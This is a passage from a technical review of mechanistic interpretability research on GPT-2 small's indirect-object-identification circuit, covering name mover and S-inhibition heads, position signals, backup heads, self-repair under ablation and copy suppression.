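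The two opposing heads, called negative name mover heads, also attend to names but lower those names' logits. With the sign of the OV part reversed, their copy score is 98%, compared with 12% for an average head.

### Which heads steer the name movers

A name mover copies whatever name it attends to, so the model's choice between "Mary" and "John" depends on which name gets more attention. The query at the final "to" must determine this. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so the keys at the first two names can't contain information about which name the second clause will repeat.

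Wang and colleagues therefore patched the route from each earlier head into the name movers' queries. Patching heads 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 significantly lowered the logit difference. When the team patched all four at once, the name movers attended less to "Mary" and more to the first "John". These heads are called S-inhibition heads because they normally reduce the name movers' attention to the subject. From the final "to", they attend mostly to the second "John", with an average attention of 0.51.

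But the S-inhibition heads also carry information about where the first "John" stands, and they don't attend to that position. They must get this information from something that earlier heads wrote at the second "John", through value composition. Patching the routes into their values picked out two pairs of heads:

- Heads 0.1 and 3.0 attend from the second "John" to the first. They are duplicate-token heads.
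- Heads 5.5 and 6.9 attend from the second "John" to "went", the token after the first. They are induction heads.

The team ran the model on repeated sequences of random tokens to see whether these heads behave this way outside the task. Heads 0.1 and 3.0 were among the three heads that attended most to an earlier copy of the current token. Heads 5.5 and 6.9 were among the five with the highest induction scores, and both raised the logit of the token that had followed the earlier copy.

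Layer 5 has another induction head, 5.1, which is not part of the circuit. In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) suggest that this is because 5.1 needs a longer match than 5.5. On random tokens, 5.1 responds strongly only when at least two tokens in a row match the earlier text, whereas 5.5 responds to one. In the example sentence, only "John" matches, because it follows "and" the first time and a comma the second.

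Induction heads need a previous-token head to mark "went" as the token that follows "John". Wang and colleagues patched the paths into the induction heads' keys at "went" and identified heads 2.2 and 4.11, which also have the highest previous-token scores on random text. They also looked for induction through query composition, which Olsson and colleagues had reported in GPT-2, but found no significant effect.

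Three more heads act on the S-inhibition heads' keys. Heads 5.8 and 5.9 attend to "went", but 5.8 does so only weakly and 5.9 also attends to tokens before "John". Head 0.10 attends from the second "John" to the first, but also attends somewhat to the words between them. It fails the random-token test, and in ordinary text it seems to detect repeats mainly when they are names. The team calls these three heads "fuzzy" and suspects that they amplify the pointer. Eight backup name movers, which take over when the regular name movers are ablated, bring the circuit's total to 26 heads.

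| Class | Heads | Attends from | Attends to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | "went" | first "John" |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | second "John" | first "John" |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | second "John" | "went" |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | final "to" | second "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | final "to" | "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | final "to" | "Mary" |
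| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | final "to" | varies, mostly "Mary" |

### Position and identity

The S-inhibition heads could steer the name movers in two ways. They could pass on the repeated name itself (which Wang and colleagues call the token signal), so that the name movers avoid "John" wherever it occurs. Or they could pass on the position where the repeated name first appeared (the position signal), so that the name movers avoid that position whatever name is there.

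In an ordinary sentence both signals favour "Mary", so the team built sentences in which the signals favour different names. They ran the model on the original sentence, replaced the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their outputs on one of the altered sentences, and recomputed the later layers. The names in the table are examples. Each logit difference is the logit of the original correct name minus that of the original incorrect name, averaged over the dataset.

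| S-inhibition outputs come from | Repeated name | Its first position | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John … John (original) | John | second | 3.55 |
| Anna and Paul … Paul | unrelated | second | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary | Mary | second | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John | John | first | −0.99 |
| Paul and Anna … Paul | unrelated | first | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary | Mary | first | −3.16 |

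In the fourth row, the heads still carry the right identity, "John", but their position signal now points at the first name, which in the original sentence is "Mary". The model follows the position signal and prefers "John". In the third row, the position is right and the identity is wrong, and the model still prefers "Mary".

A simple sum fits all six results, with an average error of 7% of the baseline:

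$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity.

The team then traced the position signal by overwriting the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads instead. Using outputs from a sentence with the position inverted produced at least 88% of the drop that came from overwriting the S-inhibition heads, while using outputs from a sentence with different names in the same positions produced less than 8% of it. So these earlier heads supply almost only position information. The S-inhibition heads can get the token signal directly, because they attend to the second "John", where the name itself is available.

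Wang and colleagues describe this as heads communicating by pointers, because the heads pass the location of a piece of information instead of the information itself. The name movers copy the name only at the last step.

Later work has found the same two signals with other methods. *InversionView* (2024) trained a decoder to read information from a head's output, and recovered both the token and the position from S-inhibition heads without using counterfactual sentences. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses the two signals as variables that a good method should locate.

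### What the position signal encodes

Wang and colleagues couldn't determine what "position" means here. They expected it to be mostly the distance between the two mentions of the subject. Adding text to the start of the sentence, which moves every name but keeps that distance, barely changed the logit difference (3.57 against 3.56).

Kissane and colleagues tested this by training a sparse autoencoder on the attention output of each layer of GPT-2 small. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, many of which are recognisable features. Hundreds of features in layer 5 were active at the second mention of the subject in at least some of the sentences, but when the researchers ablated them one at a time, only three ablations lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2. All three of these features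 respond to a repeated token, but they differ in whether its earlier occurrence came before or after the word "and".

This suggested that the signal encodes which side of "and" the repeated name was on. The researchers checked this without the autoencoders, by overwriting the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention. In one test, the new values came from a sentence with different names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions, but with the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its logit difference, measured against setting the outputs to zero. In the other test, the sentence was the same except that "alongside" replaced "and", and the model kept only 43%.

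The first test rules out distance as the main content of the signal, since the extra text changed the distance. The second shows that the signal is also not simply "first name" or "second name", because "alongside" leaves the order unchanged. With other replacements, the model kept between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"), so some of the signal survives without "and". All 15 original templates join the two names with "and", so nobody could have separated these possibilities within the original dataset.

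The ordinary behavior of induction heads may be part of the reason. In "When John and Mary went to the store, John", where the subject comes first, the token after the first "John" is "and", whereas it would be "went" if the subject came second. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports that the second "John" in the first kind of sentence activates an induction feature that raises the logit of "and", although "and" doesn't come next. This ordinary induction prediction distinguishes the two orders, so later heads can use it as a pointer without a separate mechanism for locating names.

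Feature-level analysis in the same paper also found a difference between the two name orders that the diagram of heads doesn't show. The two versions of one example sentence used largely the same heads but completely different features. The name movers found "Mary" through a feature for an entity that follows "and" when the name came after "and", and through a feature for the likely main topic of the text when it came first. This analysis covers only two prompts, so it may not hold for the whole dataset.

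Kissane and colleagues saw a related difference over 100 prompts, on the path from layer 5 through S-inhibition head 8.6 to name mover 9.9. The signal lowered attention to the name after "and" when that name was the subject, as Wang and colleagues described, but raised it when that name was the indirect object. The name "S-inhibition" therefore fits only the first case. Eight pairs of features accounted for 62% of the variation in these attention scores. The autoencoders for the later layers were too inaccurate for the researchers to trace the whole circuit in terms of features.

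### One direction that carries it, and one that only seems to

If the position signal has two values, the model could store it along a single direction in the residual stream. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, looked for such a direction at the final "to", just after layer 8, where the S-inhibition heads have written their output but the name movers have not yet read it. They used an optimiser to find the direction that best changed the answer when they copied the activation along it between two sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names.

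Copying just this one direction in the 768-dimensional stream made the model choose the wrong name in 74.8% of cases. Copying the entire stream did so in 54.8%. The single direction probably had a larger effect because the optimiser had selected it for this purpose. The S-inhibition heads write to this direction, which is also close to the one that the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. The cosine similarity between the two is 0.78, whereas it is typically about 0.03 for two random directions.

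The same optimiser also found a direction inside MLP layer 8. Copying it cut the logit difference by 46.7%, but copying the layer's whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the MLP direction is an illusion, and explained it with a tiny network that has three hidden units, $h = (x, 0, x)$, and output $2h_2 + h_3$. The signal travels through $h_3$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, while $h_2$ could affect the output but is always zero.

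Suppose the input is 1 and we patch in values from an input of 5, but only along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden units change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch has used the variation in $h_1$ to switch on the idle unit $h_2$, which makes it look as if the diagonal carries the input. The direction in the MLP layer, found purely by optimisation, failed a test for this problem, because removing the part that has no effect on the output reduced the 46.7% to 13.5%. The residual-stream location that Wang and colleagues had inferred from whole heads passed a comparable test, which hardly changed the result.

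### Sentences that should break the circuit

If the model finds the answer by detecting a repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting a short sentence about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", before John hands anything over. As a control, they made the inserted sentence about the subject instead.

| Sentences | Logit difference | Probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
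|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of the subject | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of the indirect object | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The extra sentence raises the error rate only when it mentions the indirect object a second time. Wang and colleagues used the circuit to predict this, although they concede that someone could have found these sentences without it.

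But the result also counts against the three-step algorithm. The algorithm drops every repeated name, which would leave none here, yet the model still prefers the right name in over three quarters of cases. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested similar sentences in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*. The full model had a logit difference of 2.12 when the indirect object appeared twice and 1.23 when it appeared three times. The circuit on its own, with everything outside it ablated, did better than the full model, with logit differences of 2.72 and 3.17.

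They traced this to the ablation. The circuit's duplicate-token and induction heads receive input only at the second mention of the subject, since no other name is repeated in the original task. The isolated circuit therefore doesn't detect the repetition of "Mary", so S-inhibition head 8.6 attends mainly to the second "John" and the circuit succeeds. In the full model, 8.6 divides its attention between the two repeated names, a pattern Wang and colleagues had also noticed in the S-inhibition heads.

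Nainani and colleagues also ran a new circuit search on the new sentences. They found all the original heads, with additional connections from the extra tokens. The connections overlapped with the original circuit by 92% for two mentions and 85% for three. The list of heads therefore generalizes to these sentences better than the algorithm does. The same heads handle sentences in which "drop the repeated name" gives no answer, and something missing from the three steps makes the model favor "Mary".

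### What the circuit leaves out

All 26 components of the circuit are attention heads. Wang and colleagues focused on heads because the task depends on moving information between positions, and they left the MLP layers running normally. When they ablated the MLP layers one at a time, only removing the first had a large effect, reversing the sign of the logit difference. Ablating all the others together also reversed it, to −1.1. The later MLP layers are therefore necessary as a group, and the circuit doesn't explain what they do.

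It also doesn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John". No earlier head had a significant effect on their queries, and the fuzzy heads that act on their keys are among the least understood in the circuit. The team didn't have time to examine the weights of the duplicate-token heads to check that they match identical tokens and copy position information. They also didn't work out how the induction heads' output becomes a pointer, a gap that the work on "and" has partly filled.

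### How much of this the task requires

One way to judge a 26-head circuit is to find the smallest model that can do the task. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, trained tiny transformers from scratch on a symbolic version of the task. Each sequence has a start marker, two different names, a repeat of one of them, and a middle marker. The model must then give the name that appeared only once. With six names, there are only 60 sequences. The models have no MLP layers, and their residual stream has 8 dimensions, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small.

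A single layer with one head failed. It gave each of the two names a probability of about 50%, having learned to copy both but not to choose. A single layer with two heads reached 100%. The output of one head lies closest to the sum of the two names' directions, and the output of the other closest to their difference, so that adding them cancels the wrong name:

$$(\text{right} + \text{wrong}) + (\text{right} - \text{wrong}) = 2 \times \text{right}$$

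The separation isn't perfect, since the second head also writes partly in the direction of the sum. One head is not enough because it applies the same OV matrix to every name it attends to, so it can't add some names and subtract another.

This model has no counterpart to the S-inhibition heads and passes no pointer from one layer to the next. This is possible because the repeated name in the symbolic task always comes just before the middle marker. A head can find it by position alone, so the model doesn't have to detect that a name has occurred twice. When Adhikari replaced all the name vectors with their average, the second head still attended mainly to that position. A new model trained without position information reached only about 70%.

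Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each. It did about as well as the two-head model and is closer to GPT-2 because it combines information across layers. Removing the first layer's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%. Removing it from the values cut accuracy by 93%, and from the keys by 27%. In GPT-2 small, the main connections are also through the S-inhibition heads' values and the name movers' queries. However, the published version, Adhikari (2026), says the composition works mainly through queries and keys, so the parallel with GPT-2 small is uncertain.

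Adhikari concludes that circuits in broadly trained models may be more complex than any one task needs, because their parts serve many tasks. There is good evidence of this sharing in GPT-2 small. The duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads behave the same way on random tokens as on this task, and Kissane and colleagues estimate that about 90% of the model's heads have at least two unrelated roles. Head 10.2, one of the backup name movers, also copies digits and helps complete web addresses.

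The two-head model is still a weak guide to how many of the 26 heads are dispensable. It solves an easier problem, with six names in a fixed layout. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so its perfect score doesn't show that it could handle new names or arrangements. GPT-2 small has to find the repeated name wherever it appears in the sentence, which seems hard to do without some way of detecting repetition and passing on the result.

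## Backup heads and self-repair

Removing heads is a poor way to find out which ones GPT-2 small relies on. Wang and colleagues had noticed that each type of head in their circuit came in several copies. To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, they ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, although these heads write the answer to the output and removing them should have made it collapse.

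They then repeated the path patching from every head to the logits, with the name movers still ablated, and found new heads with a strong direct effect. They took the eight strongest and called them backup name mover heads.

In the intact model, four of these eight heads closely resemble name movers. Two attend equally to "Mary" and "John" and copy both, which does little to favor either name. One attends mostly to the first "John" and copies it. The last seems to track the subjects of clauses, so in this sentence it copies the second "John".

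Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much each group of heads contributes directly to the logit difference, before and after the ablation:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers ablated | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| The other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |
| Whole model's logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

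The values for the heads don't add up to the bottom row because other components contribute too. The overall fall is 11% here, perhaps because Gong and colleagues used zero ablation and a single sentence template, while Wang and colleagues used mean ablation and 15 templates.

The eight backups tripled their contribution to the right name. The contribution of the 133 heads outside both groups rose by a slightly larger amount, from negative to positive, so about half of the recovery came from heads without the "backup" label. These heads include the two negative name movers, which normally lower the right name's logit.

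### Why a harmless ablation proves little

The usual argument from ablation goes like this:

1. Ablating a component removes what it writes.
2. Later components either carry on as before or do worse, because they have lost an input.
3. The score therefore falls by at least as much as the component was contributing.
4. So if the score hardly falls, the component was contributing hardly anything.

Step 1 holds for the name movers, whose direct contribution dropped from 2.52 to zero. Step 2 is false, and steps 3 and 4 depend on it. McGrath and colleagues had also expected the total effect of ablating a layer to be at least as large as the layer's direct effect. In a 7-billion-parameter model, they found that it was smaller for most prompts and layers. Outside the late layers, the two measures hardly correlated.

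The conclusion in step 4 is roughly right for the backup heads, but it is easy to overinterpret. They contribute little in the intact model, but the model depends on them once the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues found that ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 0.28, and ablating the eight backups reduced it by 0.30. Ablating all eleven reduced it by 1.30, about twice the sum of the eleven single-head effects (0.67). Even then, half of the original logit difference remained.

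### Redundancy, backup, self-repair and correction

A model can survive an ablation for several reasons, and the terms for them overlap.

| Term | In the intact model | After an ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy | Several components do the same job | The remaining ones carry on unchanged, and that is enough |
| Backup | A component contributes little to the job | It contributes more |
| Self-repair | Defined only by comparison with an ablated model | Changes of any kind in later parts of the model offset some of the loss |
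| Correction in normal running | A later component cancels part of what an earlier one wrote | It has less to cancel |

Backup is one form of self-repair. Correction can be another, because a component can raise the score by cancelling less as well as by contributing more. Redundancy differs from both because the surviving components don't change.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, by Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda, turns self-repair into a number:

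$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when researchers ablate a head, and ΔDE is the change in that head's own direct effect. Rushing and Nanda replace the head's output with its output on unrelated text, which usually has a direct effect near zero. The head mentioned earlier had a direct effect of 0.5, but ablating it lowered the logit by only 0.2, so self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

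The same calculation works for the three name movers, using the logit difference instead of a single logit. It gives −0.28 − (−2.52) = 2.24, so later changes made up for 89% of the loss. The result can also be negative for a head that was helping. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components did worse without their usual input.

Changes in later heads, in later MLP layers and in the final rescaling of the residual stream all play some part in self-repair, but the first proposed explanation was about training.

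### Dropout is not necessary

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused the backup heads. Dropout sets a random share of a network's activations to zero at each training step, so the network has to work with parts missing and might learn to develop backups.

McGrath and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without any dropout. They gave it factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and ablated whole attention layers by substituting outputs from 15 other prompts. In one example, when they ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the answer, while the contributions of the other attention layers hardly changed.

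They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when someone cuts one off. They admit the name overstates the effect, because on average the compensation is only partial. They also couldn't tell whether layer 20 only made up for the lost logits or also replaced information that later layers needed.

So dropout isn't necessary for self-repair, though it could make self-repair stronger. Wang and colleagues also pointed out that training is unlikely to produce perfect duplicates, but two components can look like duplicates on a narrow range of text. The backup heads fit this description. Rushing and Nanda report that on more general text, these heads sometimes move names without any ablation, so they are backups only on this task.

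### Copy suppression: repair by letting go

The negative name movers looked odd in the original study because they work against the right answer. Wang and colleagues guessed that they help the model hedge, since a confident wrong prediction is costly in training. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explained what one of them, head 10.7, does on ordinary text. Their example is "All's fair in love and", which should continue with "war":

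1. Earlier layers predict "love", a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. At "and", the head's query reflects this prediction and matches the key at "love", so the head attends there.
3. The head's OV part lowers the logit of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

To check step 2 in the weights, they gave the head a query containing only the direction that raises one token's logit, and compared it with the key of every token in the vocabulary. For 95.72% of tokens, the best match was the token's own key. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to compute their logits, so the head might simply have been matching similar vectors. A control that used the token's input representation as the query gave a weaker match, which suggests that the head responds to predictions.

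For step 3, they calculated how attending to each token would change all the logits. For 84.70% of tokens, the token's own logit was among the ten that would fall most.

They then removed everything the head does except copy suppression. They kept its attention only to the earlier tokens that the model was already predicting most strongly (the top 5%), and kept only the part of its output that lowers those tokens' logits. With $D$ as the average shift in the model's predictions, measured by KL divergence, the share of the head's effect that this explains is

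$$1 - \frac{D_{\text{only copy suppression kept}}}{D_{\text{head's direct effect ablated}}} = 76.9\%$$

The share was 88.1% in the 1% of cases where ablating the head changed the predictions most. This is unusually good coverage for an account of a single head on general text, although McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses strongly.

In the Mary-and-John sentence, the name movers predict "Mary", which is already in the text. Head 10.7 therefore attends to it and lowers its logit, as it would for any copied token. When researchers ablate the name movers, much of the prediction disappears, so the head suppresses "Mary" less. This lets the logit of "Mary" recover without any other component replacing the name movers. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in this task to the two negative heads.

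When the name movers copy a name, negative heads attend to it more and backup heads attend to it less. After the name movers are ablated, the backup heads attend to "Mary" more and copy it.

The two kinds of head also respond to different information. McDougall and colleagues removed the part along the output direction of "Mary" from the changes that the ablation causes in the queries of later heads. This made little difference for most backup heads, so they must respond to something else that the name movers write, which McDougall and colleagues don't identify.

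Negative head 11.10 also acts as a backup for the other negative head, 10.7. Once 10.7 has lowered a token's logit, 11.10 has less to suppress, so ablating 10.7 makes 11.10 suppress more.

McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in the Pythia models, which were trained without dropout. But those models also use separate matrices for embedding input tokens and scoring output tokens, so the comparison doesn't show that dropout explains the difference. Researchers still don't know why negative heads form. Head 10.7 reduces the model's overconfidence, as expected under the hedging idea, but McDougall and colleagues point out that this could be a side effect of suppressing naive copying.

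### Rescaling the residual stream

Some self-repair comes from LayerNorm rather than from later heads or neurons. Just before the unembedding, LayerNorm divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. A head that supports the right answer usually writes in a similar direction to other components, so ablating it tends to shorten the stream. LayerNorm then divides by a smaller number, which amplifies everything that remains.

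For a head with nothing after it but LayerNorm, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. A tiny change in the divisor is enough. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.3 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. Rescaling by 2% has made good more than half of the loss.

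Rushing and Nanda looked at the 2% of tokens on which one head in Pythia-160M had its largest direct effect. The ratio was above 1 on 91% of these tokens with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Zero-ablating another head in the last layer could raise the correct token's logit, even though the head had been supporting that token.

Across many layers and models, the researchers estimate that rescaling restores around 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to cap each token's share between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they describe the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists rather than a precise measurement. The paper's summary describes the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity.

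Rescaling doesn't account for the backup name movers. When Gong and colleagues held the divisor at its intact value, the backups kept 81% of their growth in importance, while the average growth of other heads fell below zero.

### Neurons that erase less

Late MLP layers also contribute to self-repair. In the Chinchilla model, McGrath and colleagues found that these layers lowered the logit of the token the attention layers were promoting, and lowered it less after an ablation. This is called erasure. If an early component adds $x$ to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting $0.7x$, the early component's direct effect is $x$, but ablating it removes both contributions and lowers the logit by only $0.3x$. The formula therefore gives a self-repair of $0.7x$.

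Rushing and Nanda traced self-repair to small groups of neurons. In the final MLP layer of Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases, though which neuron did so depended on the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten compensating neurons on more than 16% of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda suspect that, beyond these few neurons, about 40% of the final layer's neurons change slightly after an ablation, in directions that largely cancel out.

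### How complete is the repair?

The early evidence came from narrow tasks and, in the Chinchilla experiments, from removing whole layers. Rushing and Nanda instead ablated single heads on ordinary training text, using a million tokens for each of the smaller models. They found self-repair in many later-layer heads in every model family they tested, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama, though the repair was usually incomplete. The models ranged from 124 million to 7 billion parameters.

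Self-repair was also very noisy. For the same head, changes in later layers might compensate for almost none of the loss on one token and more than all of it on the next, where the model did better without the head. Some heads in Pythia-410M had large direct effects that were not clearly related to how much ablating them hurt the model's performance. A rule such as "late heads are 70% repaired" therefore doesn't fit the data.

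Researchers looking for a circuit mostly need to know whether a head belongs to it. A few heads usually matter far more than the rest, and partial self-repair won't hide them. Self-repair is more likely to hide borderline heads, and heads in narrow tasks like this one, where the repair can be nearly complete.

Rushing and Nanda also consider a more general explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the final answer, which each layer tends to improve. Several heads can then do the same job, and the first to do it also signals that the job is done. If researchers ablate that head, the signal is missing and a later head does the job.

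Some evidence supports this. When Rushing and Nanda gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backup heads began to move names. They also found that some heads in GPT-2 medium contribute less when the head's own output is added to its input, as if the head had already acted. But previous-token and induction heads don't seem to be repaired, though the paper calls this evidence anecdotal. A circuit with as many dependent steps as this one also doesn't look like a series of refinements to the same answer.

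### Finding backups before they are needed

To find backup heads that researchers don't already know about, Gong and colleagues measure how much ablating each candidate head changes the model's output, first in the intact model and then with the name movers ablated. They rank the heads by how much this effect grows from the first measurement to the second.

ROC-AUC measures the ranking's quality as the chance that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing gives 0.5. The method, which compares the intact and ablated models, scored 0.941, while the best standard metric from the intact model alone scored 0.665. Measuring importance only after the ablation scored 0.758, so most of the gain comes from comparing the two states.

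They also proved that single-component measurements of the intact model can miss a backup entirely. Let $q$ be 1 when the name movers are present and 0 when they aren't. Let $b$ be the backup's activity, normally 1, and let $w$ be a push towards the right answer. The model's output is

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \left[\,q + (1-q)\,b\,\right]w$$

When the name movers are present, the bracket equals 1 for any value of $b$, so neither ablating the backup nor slightly changing its activity has any effect. An irrelevant component with the same activity, which doesn't appear in the equation, would give the same readings. When the name movers are removed, the bracket equals $b$, so the result depends on the backup.

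The proof shows that backup heads can be completely hidden, but the real ones aren't, since they already contribute 0.57 in the intact model. Gong and colleagues could identify them fairly well there by ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers, which scored 0.93. The proof doesn't cover scores like this, because they compare components instead of examining one at a time.

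The 0.941 score also needs care, because only four of the eight backups were among the method's top eight heads, and because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by ablating the name movers, which favors a method that does the same. To address the second problem, Gong and colleagues built another reference set of five heads from the intact model alone, using the heads' attention, copying and direct contribution to the logit difference. Their method scored 0.983 on this set. Ablating other trios of heads whose removal did similar damage exposed the backups no better than chance, with an average score of about 0.40.

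The evidence is weaker outside this circuit. The method's ranking agreed with a direct measure of repair in 11 of 12 tests on four types of head, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, Gong and colleagues ablated the four strongest induction heads and used the method to choose ten more. Removing these ten hurt performance more than removing ten random heads in every model, but in three of the eight, choosing the next-strongest induction heads worked better than using the method.

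### Does anything switch on?

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until an ablation activates them. Ahmad and colleagues disagree, arguing that the compensating components always respond to the ablated one and that an ablation only reveals this.

Their experiments use the dose scale introduced earlier, on which λ runs from +1 (a component's normal value) to −1 (its value on the opposite prompt). They set a "core" component to various doses and measured the contribution $E_r$ of a later component $r$ to the right answer. Between −1 and +1, they found approximately a straight line:

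$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

If the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, $r$ contributes more as the core's signal weakens, and they call $r$ a counterweight. If the slope is positive, $r$ passes the core's signal on, and they call $r$ a relay.

One counterweight is a neuron in Gemma-2-9B, studied on a task of judging statements true or false. For true statements, its own term is −0.33 and its slope is −0.73. At the normal dose it contributes −1.06, which pushes against the correct answer. Its contribution shrinks to −0.33 at the midpoint and reaches +0.40 at full reversal. These values all lie on the same line, though a researcher who compared only the two ends might conclude that the neuron had started compensating for the reversal.

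Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 such neurons and other directions in four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose ones whose weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Of these, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights and 16 were relays. The weights alone predicted the size of the slopes fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

In GPT-2 small, they used name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and measured the ten heads in layers 10 and 11 that could respond:

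| Head | Role | Slope | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup, though not one of the original eight | −0.058 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | Yes |
| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | No |
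| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | No |

All seven heads that follow the law are counterweights. Head 10.7 has by far the steepest slope, as the work on copy suppression would suggest. Head 11.10's response was nonlinear, but it became linear when the researchers also controlled 10.7. This fits the earlier finding that 11.10 compensates for changes in 10.7.

The evidence for an exact straight line is weak even between −1 and +1, before the response levels off. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to three doses in this range and used them to predict the responses at two doses in between. In the four larger models, the lines captured 65% to 91% of the variation, but a gentle curve predicted the new points better. They showed that the response is smooth and roughly proportional, which counts against a sudden switch, because a switch would produce a flat stretch followed by a jump. The results also come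 from only one task in the larger models and ten heads in GPT-2 small, and a different choice of reference values made all ten heads pass the test.

### Whether the two accounts conflict

The data of Gong and colleagues support their opponents' view that the backup heads do not act like a switch. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers' output in steps of a quarter, the size of the backups' output rose almost evenly, from 1 to 1.038, 1.077, 1.114 and 1.150, with no threshold. These are averages over eight heads, so a single head could still behave like a switch, but "dormant" is a misleading word for the group.

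The proof about hidden backups still holds, because a counterweight can be hidden too. Suppose a head's own term is 0.1 and its slope is −0.1. At the normal dose the head contributes exactly zero, so ablating it changes nothing, but at the midpoint it contributes 0.1. Finding the slope requires measuring the head at two doses, as Gong and colleagues' method does when it compares the intact model with the ablated one.

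The accounts seem to differ on head 10.6. Gong and colleagues present it as a typical backup, whose direct contribution rises from 0.07 to 0.21 when the name movers are removed. Ahmad and colleagues found a slope too small to distinguish from zero. One reason may be that they left name mover 10.0 intact.

Another possible explanation is that their doses swap one name for the other, so the core keeps writing names. A head that responds to whether any name has been copied, regardless of which one, would hardly react to this swap. This would also fit McDougall and colleagues' finding that the backups depend little on the output direction of "Mary". Neither 2026 study tests this explanation, so for now the counterweight account is well supported for the negative heads and less so for the backups.

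### Correction between neighbouring layers

If later components routinely counteract earlier ones, the effect should be visible without ablation. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, looked for this effect in seven model families. They measured the cosine similarity between what each layer adds to the residual stream and what the next layer adds. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.

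In five families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the similarity between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 and went as low as −0.4, so each layer partly undid the work of the one before it. Layers further apart showed no such opposition. In OLMo 7B, the pattern was still missing 5% of the way through training and had begun to appear by 21%.

Patrawala and colleagues then varied the strength of one layer's output, and the next layer's correction changed almost in proportion. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the same direction as the missing contribution, which looks like self-repair. They caution that this last effect may have a separate cause.

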